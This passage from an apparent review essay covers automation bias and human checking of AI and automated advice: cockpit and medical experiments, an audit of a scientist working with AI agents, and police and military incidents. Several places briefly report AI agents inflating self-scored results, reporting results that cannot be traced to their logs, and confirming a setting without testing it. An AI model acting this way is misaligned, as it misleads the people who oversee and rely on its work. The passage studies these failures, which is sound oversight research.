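(Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the unannounced events, but her averages and totals fit 59%.)

The control group, who had only the gauges and map, caught nearly all the events that the other students missed. The gauges were therefore easy to read, and most of the omissions can be attributed to the presence of the aid. Mistakes made when the aid was right came to about 6%. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the difference between the groups should alarm cockpit designers. But the students with the aid did better overall, because it was right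 far more often than it was wrong. Removing it would have prevented a few conspicuous errors but led to a larger number of ordinary ones.

The aid was right 94% of the time on each measure. The students estimated its accuracy at only about 82% but followed it anyway, so ignorance of its faults does not explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both types.

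Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, ordering students to verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no measurable difference. Explaining omission and commission errors to the students beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but did not affect omissions. The lack of benefit from a second person fits the earlier calculations about dependent checks, since both people watched the same screen with the same aid.

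### Why people follow a false instruction

People may follow a computer's bad advice because they don't check it, or because they check, see that the instruments contradict it, and still prefer the computer. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which the cockpit computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, each with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On average they showed no preference for the computer and went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that participants in her earlier work had mostly failed to check. That is plausible, but reading two percentages on paper is much easier than noticing a gauge while steering.

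*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a German experiment in which engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The students had to click on each reading to see it, so the researchers knew which ones they had opened. When the aid gave its first false diagnosis, 18 participants followed it. Seven of them had not opened all the readings needed to test the diagnosis, but the other 11 had and still followed it.

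Students who caught the false diagnosis spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted it. Those who missed it looked at these readings no longer than usual, which suggests that they did not take them in. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In a second experiment, they stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked participants what they had seen. They concluded that people can fail to check the readings, see the contradiction but discount it, or open the right reading without taking it in.

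Recordings used to reconstruct an incident can show that evidence was available, and perhaps that it was on the screen, but not that the person took it in. The Vincennes tapes recorded most button presses, and a log of a human-AI pipeline might record which documents a reviewer opened. Asking the person afterwards is not a reliable way to find out what they noticed. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits, the pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

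Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it covers all these cases. They argue that it misdescribes several different causes and leads organisations to favour training or new procedures, which address only some of them. A person who never opened the reading may need more time or an easier way to check. If a person opened it and saw nothing, telling them to check more often could just produce more checks in which they see nothing.

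### Aircraft identification with advice from an AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, returned to friend-or-foe identification with a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. After five practice rounds they completed ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They answered, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished "extensive testing and training", and whether the advice was right.

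People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. In the statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those in between, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice, and the description of how the AI had been tested mainly influenced them. Participants who had done well during practice changed their answers less often.

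Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to beginners' overconfidence, which fades as people learn what AI gets wrong. But changing an answer can correct a mistake or introduce one, so the low rate of changes among experienced people might reflect good judgement or stubbornness. A further analysis supports good judgement, because among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

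A bigger problem is that participants did barely better than chance at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has no particular reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's, so following bad advice in that position shows little bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The difference remained after the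 researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI.

Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials. The researchers label this "algorithm aversion", but caution that it may reflect people's confidence in their first answers instead of distrust of the AI. The figure is probably also misleading because the trials counted seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. The groups' totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, about 524 and 1,560. A cadet who was right from the start and stayed right would then count as having rejected correct advice. The comparison of wrong switches is more dependable because it counts only cases in which someone abandoned a right answer.

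The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. This would be sensible in service, but it could not help them in the experiment because the researchers made advisers described as tested and untested right equally often.

### What newer studies add

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, is the broadest baseline for earlier AI systems. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average the pair did worse than the better partner alone. Pairs tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person and to do worse when it was the AI. As AI improves at a task, a human reviewer may therefore become more likely to overturn a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

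*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice both corrected medical experts' errors and introduced new ones. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with the advice. Across 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold 67 times. It corrected an error in 29 of those cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the estimates less accurate when a reversal occurred.

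*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice did far more damage. In that study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Part of each drop comes from losing useful help, so measuring the harm alone would require readings made without any advice.

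Some of the contrast may arise because the tumour experts, like the cadets, committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the radiologists did not. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of earlier findings, reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. The two medical tasks differ too much for their results alone to prove this. Still, a ship's crew is usually in a position like the radiologists', because it sees the software's label along with the track. Experiments that ask for an answer first may therefore underestimate how often a label misleads a crew.

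Explanations are a less dependable remedy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. In a trial with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. An interface that lets users approve a suggestion with one button but makes them fill in a form to reject it could have the same effect.

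Displays of confidence have a similar weakness. In the position paper *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) warn that users may take a confidence signal or fluent wording as evidence that an answer is right, although the signal can mean different things on different tasks. A confidence figure can help only if the system is right more often when the figure is high.

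Showing people an AI's evidence before its answer has not clearly helped either. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a trial in which 552 American adults practised checking health claims. Some saw an AI's answer first, others saw its evidence first, and the rest practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without an AI answer. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and if anything slightly worse. Because the AI had always been right, the trial measured what people learned from good cues and did not test how they would handle a bad one.

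Newer studies have moved from testing whether people follow wrong advice to testing which arrangements make them do so. They tell us less about the newest AI systems than their dates suggest, because several used prepared answers instead of a working model. A current model may be wrong less often and give more persuasive reasons when it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

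Results can improve even when reviewers become less vigilant. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches half of the errors, so 5% get through. If a better AI is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors, 0.9% get through. Investigators who examine only the remaining failures will find an inattentive person in nearly all of them.

### Varying the cue and the evidence separately

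A crossed design would show how much of a failure comes from the cue and how much from the person. The experimenter varies whether the cue is correct and, separately, whether the participant can consult independent evidence (information that the cue's fault does not affect). For the returning fighter, the cue might be the software's label, and the independent evidence might be an answer from the carrier about which aircraft are still out. A third group of trials has no cue. The error rates below are invented.

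| Label on the track | Carrier can answer | Carrier cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 10% wrong | 50% wrong |
| Correct label | 4% wrong | 8% wrong |
| False label | 40% wrong | 92% wrong |

When the label was correct and the officers had nothing else to consult, 8% of their decisions were wrong, because they misread the label or refused to believe it. When the label was false and the carrier didn't answer, 92% were wrong, but hardly anyone could have done better, so the fault lies with whatever produced the label.

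The most useful figure is the 40% error rate in the bottom row, where the label is false and the carrier can correct it. This condition alone would not explain the errors, since the carrier's answers might have been hard to understand. That can't be the main reason, because officers with the carrier's answer and no label are wrong only 10% of the time (top row). The false label added 30 percentage points of error. The carrier's answer still prevented more than half of the mistakes, since officers with a false label and no answer from the carrier are wrong 92% of the time.

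An investigator often can't tell from an incident alone which cell of this table it belongs in. The Gettysburg's crew had a misleading label, and people on the carrier knew that jets were landing, so the case seems to belong at the bottom left. But if a question to the carrier could not have got through in time, the case belongs at the bottom right, and the crew's decision looks quite different.

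Existing experiments each cover part of the table. Skitka's flight experiment has no condition without independent evidence (the right-hand column), because the students always had accurate gauges. Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots in icing conditions, as described by Manzey and colleagues, also lacks this condition. Pilots with correct advice made better decisions than pilots with no aid, and those with wrong advice made worse ones, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sets out an experiment on fact-checking that varies whether the AI is right, its stated confidence and the explanation it gives. This design lacks the right-hand column too, because participants can open the source documents in every condition.

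Horowitz and Kahn come closest to isolating the effect of missing visual evidence. They randomised whether the advice was right, and in the harder rounds they completely hid one of the aircraft's identifying features, so participants could no longer verify the answer by eye. Participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds. But the harder rounds always came last, and the difficulty settings also varied the time limit, so the extra switching might come from the missing evidence, time pressure or fatigue. An experiment that isolated the missing evidence would mix both types of round in random order and keep the time limit the same.

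*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* has a similar flaw. Participants always had the AI for the first four test claims and lost it for the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the other, but the drop could reflect either the loss of the AI or tiredness. The paper rightly recommends randomising when the AI is available.

Even a complete crossed design needs a record of what people looked at, since the Berlin students opened evidence that they did not absorb. It also needs many participants if false cues are to be as rare as in real use. If one track in every 100 had a false label, eight teams handling 100 tracks each would encounter eight false labels in total, or four for each cell in the bottom row. Making half the labels false would provide enough cases, but participants may soon learn to distrust every label.

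### How well volunteers stand in for crews

Horowitz and Kahn thought the general public was a reasonable substitute for the people who would identify aircraft in service. Later results from West Point count against that, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Military training may be the reason, but the groups also differed in nationality and sex, and AI progressed rapidly in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets were also not experienced air defence operators.

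*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across 13 studies. Automation bias was common among paid online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks, who earn more by finishing quickly. It was much weaker or absent when specialists did work resembling their own. This suggests that rates from online experiments overstate the problem for trained crews. However, wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists on familiar work, so expertise is not a reliable safeguard.

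Motivation may matter as much as skill. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That second comparison was not randomised, so conscientiousness may explain both differences.

Laboratory tasks also leave out conditions that could make a crew do worse. Skitka's students faced an event about every 40 seconds, whereas an operator on a ship may watch harmless tracks for weeks. Her pairs had no captain whose confidence might keep a subordinate from speaking up, as happened on the Greeneville. The TADMUS teams had real ranks and experience, but there were only eight teams.

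These differences make the percentages poor forecasts for a warship. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over, because airline pilots, radiologists and Navy officers have made errors similar to the students'. The Navy could measure its own rates by running the crossed design during routine training. A simulator can attach a false label to occasional tracks and control whether the carrier can answer, while the consoles record what each officer selects.

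## Who makes and who catches errors when people work with AI agents

In the experiments on automated cues, the researchers knew which cues were false because they had written them. In real work, nobody knows beforehand which information is false, but a full record of what people and machines told each other can show which errors somebody noticed. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept such a record in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, which follows one scientist working with a team of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools). For each correction, they identified who had introduced the error, who had caught it and who had fixed it.

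### One scientist and five agents

The scientist was mapping thin films of nanoparticles at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. In the main sample, tiny rods either lie flat in layers or stand upright in a hexagonal pattern. An X-ray beam hits one spot at a time, and the scattered X-rays show how the rods there are arranged. After each measurement, the team chose the next spot based on the results so far.

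This usually takes three experts. Here the scientist gave instructions in ordinary language to five agents, which ran mainly on one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8:

- The Team Lead turned the scientist's aims into tasks for the other four.
- The Operator ran the X-ray equipment.
- The Analyst turned each scattering pattern into numbers, such as the direction of the rods.
- The GP agent chose where to measure next. It used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts values at unmeasured points and how uncertain each prediction is.
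- The Writer produced live reports and maps.

An early error in this loop can misdirect every later step. For example, if the Analyst misreads a pattern, the GP agent may send the beam to the wrong place. The three sessions lasted more than 50 hours and produced 4,794 messages. The scientist wrote about a sixth of these messages but less than 1% of the text.

### Introducer, catcher and fixer

After the sessions, an auditing program built on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, searched the transcripts for corrections, meaning messages that showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. It made two separate passes, and two of three further checks had to confirm any correction that only one pass found. The program then looked for the message that introduced the error, the one in which somebody first caught it and the one that reported the fix. A link between messages counted only if two of three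 checks confirmed it.

An error's introducer marks its entry point and its catcher marks the recovery point that worked, but the coding does not include recovery points that somebody missed. In the third session, the scientist wanted measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the Team Lead confirmed that the software had a setting for this. The scientist then noticed on the Writer's map that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and the GP agent corrected the code. The coding lists the scientist as the catcher but omits the Team Lead's earlier check, which confirmed the setting without testing whether it worked. Similarly, the navigator of the Tornado shot down in 2003 had checked his IFF switches but could not check the signal.

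Two OpenAI models reviewed all 392 corrections and accepted 84% and 79% of them with every link intact. A human annotator accepted 18 of 21. The reviewers judged only corrections that the auditing program had found, so they could not determine how many it had missed.

### Who caught whose errors

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Involved two or more participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |
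| One participant introduced, caught and fixed the error | 13% | 7% | 9% |
| Specialist agents' errors that the human caught | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Team Lead's errors that the human caught | 23% | 5% | 17% |
| All agents' errors that the human caught | 19% | 9% | 21% |

The second and third rows do not add up to 100% because many corrections had no fixer. In 32% to 41% of cases, only a mistaken statement had to change.

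Luthra and colleagues highlight the rise from 12% to 26% in the human's share of catches, but that rise covers only the four specialist agents. With the Team Lead included, the scientist did about as well in the first session as in the third. The counts are also small. In the first session the scientist caught 3 of the specialists' 24 errors, and one more catch would have raised the share from 12% to 17%.

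Adding the three sessions together shows who checked whom. This table omits 36 errors that the audit could not trace to an introducing message.

| Introduced by | Errors | Caught by the introducer | Caught by the human | Caught by the Team Lead | Caught by another specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 2 | – | 14 | 5 |
| Team Lead | 190 | 88 | 27 | – | 75 |
| Specialists | 145 | 39 | 26 | 66 | 14 |

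Agents caught 84% of the known errors that agents made. This is somewhat surprising, since these agents all used the same model, and models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. But each specialist also had its own information about its program and recent work, so it could detect when the Team Lead had described them wrongly. An agent can be a useful check on a copy of itself if it has access to different evidence. It is less likely to catch a mistake that comes from how the model understands the physics.

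The scientist caught errors mostly by checking whether results made sense. For example, the scientist noticed that measurements had drifted towards the hexagonal areas when the aim was to study the layered ones, and this led the agents to find a bias in how the software chose positions. The scientist also spotted orientations that the Analyst had calculated from patterns with no valid peak. The agents found the causes of these problems in code and logs and made almost all the repairs, with the scientist reporting only one fix in the three sessions.

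The agents caught mistakes that they could check against a file or a measurement. The scientist gave the wrong data folder, a value off by a factor of ten and an inaccurate distance to the detector, and once said that the team had collected no data when the files were already on disk. Agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 known errors. The technician on the submarine Greeneville, by contrast, did not tell his captain that a ship was close. The agents had the easier task, though, because a disagreement is much easier to settle with a file on disk than with a hurried sonar calculation. These examples do not show what an agent would do if the scientist insisted on a mistaken interpretation.

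### What a shorter memory changed

The second session provides some evidence about lost context. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. The Team Lead's window in the second session was a fifth as large as in the other two, and the software compacted the conversation 21 times, but only once or twice in each of the others.

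The Team Lead caught 36% of its own errors in that session, against 47% in the first and 58% in the third. Specialists caught 59% of them, about twice their share in the other sessions. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the smaller context window may be the reason. The Team Lead introduced 5.6 known errors per 100 messages in the first session and 5.8 in each of the others, so compaction did not visibly cause more errors. It seems to have made the Team Lead worse at noticing them, perhaps because the summaries left out details that would have contradicted a false statement. The sessions also had different goals, so a proper test would repeat the same work with both window sizes.

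### Errors that nobody caught

The audit starts from corrections, so the figures above leave out any errors that nobody noticed. In the third session, the scientist caught 26 of the agents' 121 known errors, or 21%. If another 121 went unnoticed, the true share would be 11%. The totals also don't show which session went best, because the 162 corrections in the second session could reflect more mistakes or better checking.

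The missing errors are probably not a random sample either. The scientist catches what looks wrong on a map, and the agents catch what conflicts with a file or a program. An error that produces a plausible map and working code could escape both.

The X-ray record contains the cases that accident inquiries seldom examine, in which somebody doubts the display and turns out to be right. But neither kind of record gives the total number of errors, which an analyst would need to judge how reliable the people and machines were.

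Researchers could estimate the total number of errors by having two reviewers search the same work independently. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's errors, so the 30 are probably about half of all the errors. That suggests a total of 60, of which the two have found 50 and missed 10. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so two copies of one model would be a poor choice.

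A full log at least lets people search for errors later. Luthra and colleagues cite Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, who found that failures in AI-run research were often hard to detect from the finished paper but much easier to find with the full logs and code. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that most papers written by leading AI agents on open research problems reported results that could not be traced to the agents' own logs. Similarly, checking the nanoparticle maps against the raw measurements might reveal errors that do not appear in any message.

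### A car that asked the right question

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a human remote assistance agent in Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the US transport safety board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). Nobody was hurt.

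The January car had done the right thing until a person told it otherwise. But similar incidents had begun with a software fault. Waymo had found a problem that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company updated the software in November 2025. An investigator who assumed that the January car had the same fault would have tried to fix the software, when the error came from the person's instruction.

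The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or described what the remote agent could see. The agent may have answered carelessly despite a clear video, or the camera or connection may have provided a poor view. In either case, the system let one mistaken answer override a correct stop. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to remote work.

### An invented football match

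In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended barring supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The city council's Safety Advisory Group agreed on 16 October. On 24 October the police gave the group a written report that mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United, which never took place. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a British parliamentary inquiry, found that the false reference came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

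According to Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, the invented match was not in the briefing that preceded the decision. The match therefore did not persuade the group to impose the ban, although the group was relying on the new report to reconsider the ban. AI may still have played a part earlier. The Committee found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and that some of them came from an AI search. Cooke thought the letter's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

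People also introduced errors without Copilot. The report said 5,000 police officers were deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told Cooke they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable later called the figure a "professional assumption". The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said a Maccabi supporter was the one thrown in. Neither inquiry establishes where that reversal began. An officer took handwritten notes at a video meeting with the Dutch police, turned them into an email and threw them away, and nobody recorded the meeting.

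The force had several chances to catch the errors. Some of the report's contents bypassed the force's intelligence unit, which should have validated them. The advisory group asked for a clearer rationale but did not test the facts. In December, MPs asked about the West Ham match, and the chief constable denied that the reference to it came from an AI search. He told them in January that the force did not use AI, and corrected himself six days later. The Committee accepted that his staff had not told him about Copilot, but criticised him for not finding out.

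Cooke and the Committee both concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, meaning that officers too readily accepted claims that fitted their view of the fans. This explains why false claims from both people and Copilot got through. In August 2026 the IOPC (2026), which investigates police conduct, said it was examining the actions of five people, including a staff member alleged to have found inaccurate AI results and done nothing to keep them out of briefings. It has not yet made findings.

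### A warning outside the database

On 28 February 2026, an air strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, so the evidence about any role AI played in the strike comes from press reports.

A Chinese summary of American coverage, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), relays officials' account of the Pentagon's findings on an attack that hit an Iranian primary school. The United States had listed the site as military years earlier. By 2019, intelligence analysts had noticed that its use had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, to flag outdated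 information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

If this account is right, people were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to perform. The account does not show that Maven made an error of its own. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target, but a recommendation based on an outdated record would have repeated an error already in the database.

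### How far the comparison with air defence holds

Unreported faults appear in both settings. The Gettysburg's watch did not know that its IFF was failing, and the senior police officers did not know that a colleague had used Copilot. In each case, knowing this would have helped people judge how much to trust the information they had. Central Command's reported belief about Maven is similar, but the evidence for it is weaker.

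Context also gets lost when work is handed over. The change of watch on the Gettysburg resembles the compaction of the Team Lead's conversation, except that the specialists kept their own records and could correct it. Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, expect the same problem in automated ports when supervisors lose their connection and an AI system carries on without them. They propose logs that supervisors could review on their return, but have not tested the idea.

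The best-documented similarity is that checks shared one source. The police repeated the same false claims about Amsterdam in a letter, a report and evidence to MPs, much as several men on the Vincennes may have repeated one misreading of the altitude. Luthra and colleagues also cite Zhong and colleagues, who found that AI agents inflated their results when they could score their own work. Zhong and colleagues therefore had a separate agent score the results on data that the first agent had not used.

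The differences are less clear. A language model presents its interpretation in finished sentences, whereas a ship's display may show only "unknown". *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of earlier research, warns that fluent output can create an illusion of correctness and that one agent's errors can become the next agent's input. The invented match fits that description, since it came with a date and the name of a competition. But the police also accepted the figure of 5,000 officers, which a person had supplied, so the case does not show that they accepted the match because Copilot's output was fluent.

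Language models are not the only machines that report things that do not exist. By one account, radar interference in 2003 made a Patriot battery detect a missile that wasn't there. A false track starts with a real signal, which engineers can look for, while Copilot may have had no source for the West Ham match. But anyone with West Ham's fixture list could have disproved the match in minutes, while the Patriot crew had only seconds to judge the track.

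A complete log is an advantage of AI agents, but only if somebody keeps it. The Vincennes recorded its tracks and most button presses but not its internal voice circuits. The X-ray transcripts include every message between the participants, but not what the scientist looked at or thought without writing it down. The police had neither a recording nor the original notes of their most important meeting. MPs learned that an officer's claim had come from an AI tool only after two hearings and a letter.

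The X-ray team also had far more time than a ship's crew. When the scientist asked for a change to the running experiment, the first measurement under the new settings came a median of 22 minutes later. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes in all, so the scientist's rate of catching errors doesn't show what the captain could have achieved. The police had more than two weeks between their first briefing to the advisory group and the report with the invented match, but nobody used that time to look the match up.

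## Finding the decisive error in logs of AI agents

The audit of the X-ray sessions started from errors that somebody had corrected. When a run by several AI agents fails, nobody has corrected the error in time, and an analyst has to search the log for the agent and the step responsible. Researchers call this failure attribution. It resembles the process tracing of naval incidents, except that software can do much of the searching and an analyst can sometimes restart the agents from the middle of the run.

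### The earliest correction that would have worked

Most researchers look for the decisive error, the earliest step in a failed run whose correction would have turned failure into success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define it formally. Let *Z* equal 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. Keep everything before step *t* of the failed run, replace the action at *t* with a correct one, and let the agents continue from there. If the resulting run is τₜ, the decisive error is step

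*d* = min { *t* : *Z*(τₜ) = 1 }

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at step *d*.

Suppose four agents must decide whether to reorder a spare part. The warehouse has 150 left and needs more.

1. The Reader opens the stock report and records 1,500.
2. The Clerk copies 1,500 into a spreadsheet.
3. The Writer summarises the spreadsheet as "stock is ample".
4. The Buyer cancels the order, and the warehouse runs out.

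Recording 150 at step 1 would have saved the order, as would entering 150 in the spreadsheet, writing that stock was low, or leaving the order alone. All four steps pass the test, and step 1 is the decisive error because it comes first. Without the word "earliest", an analyst could equally blame the Buyer, who acted sensibly on the summary.

The decisive error is often at the entry point, but not always. If the Clerk had corrected the Reader's figure and the Writer had then misread 150 as 1,500, the first false figure would have entered at step 1, but the decisive error would be at step 3.

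The result also depends on what counts as a correction. Suppose the Reader had correctly recorded 150 and the Clerk had typed 1,500. The Reader would have made no mistake, but an urgent warning from it might have saved the order. Analysts therefore need to separate the steps that introduced an error from those that merely could have prevented it.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a real case in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ended up in the final answer. An analyst who traced the answer back to its source would find a correct calculation. BLADE therefore checks at each handoff whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully. Adding these checks raised the accuracy of step attribution by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage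 points on four sets of failed runs, while using only information about which steps relied on which gave mixed results.

### How often programs find the step

The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs, 126 by automatically assembled teams and 58 by a team that people designed. Experts read the logs and marked the agent and step they considered decisive. They did not rerun the agents, so each label is an informed opinion about what a correction would have achieved.

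The dataset's creators compared three ways of asking a language model to find the decisive error. They showed it the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time and asked whether the error had occurred yet, or repeatedly asked which half of the remaining log contained the error. With the best method, the model named the right agent just over half the time. It was much worse at identifying the right step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original step accuracies as 25.5% for the automatically assembled teams and 8.8% for the hand-built one.

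Accuracy at identifying the agent can be misleading, because a model can pick the right agent for the wrong reason. In tests reported in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built team's runs but the right step in only 6.9%. In almost nine out of ten cases where it had the right agent, it chose the wrong step.

Newer methods do better. The last three rows below come from tests by Jin and colleagues.

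| Method | Right step, automatically assembled teams | Right step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Original results, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| CHIEF, which maps how steps depend on each other | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

ReCast feeds the log to a language model and records the model's internal activity at each step. A small network trained on other failed runs then uses this activity, rather than a written answer from the model, to pick out the step with the decisive error.

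ReCast's 45.4% is the best result in that comparison, but Naagarajan and Streif put the published record for the automatically assembled teams at 52%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports beating the previous best by 4.40 points on those teams' runs and by 3.45 points, or two more runs out of 58, on the hand-built team's. If the previous best was that 52%, the new method finds the labelled step in about 56% of the automatically assembled teams' runs. As of late 2026, the best programs find the labelled step in roughly half of the runs by automatically assembled teams and a third of the hand-built team's.

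Scores are far higher on *Who&When Pro*, a successor with 12,326 failed runs. Each run repeats the start of a successful run exactly until one error is inserted, so the error's location is known. ReCast found 91.4% of these errors after training on similar runs. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the insertion leaves clues. In one subset, no step after the error contained any reasoning, and choosing the last step with reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. The 91.4% score is therefore a poor guide to how well ReCast would find errors that occur naturally, although it may not have relied on such clues.

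### What kinds of failure occur

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the kind of mistake, which a step number does not show. Six experts examined 150 traces (records of runs) and identified 14 types of failure. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 traces with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model using the same categories reached 0.77, and Cemri and colleagues used it to label 1,642 traces.

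| Class | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores the task's requirements, repeats steps or does not know when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores a colleague's input or does not ask for clarification | 32.3% |
| Verification | The team stops too early, or checks its work badly or not at all | 23.5% |

In a subset of 210 traces, the shares were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, so the ranking is more stable than the exact percentages. The high agreement between annotators was measured on only 15 traces. It shows that annotators can apply the labels consistently, but it doesn't establish that the labelled failures caused the bad outcomes. Cemri and colleagues found that verification failures were frequent in successful runs too.

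*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs and found that failures to recover and agreement on wrong answers outweighed isolated first mistakes. This is a reason to look beyond the decisive error. In the stock example, teaching the Reader to read better would prevent one kind of mistake, while making the Buyer check the report before cancelling an order could catch several.

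### Repairing one step and running the rest again

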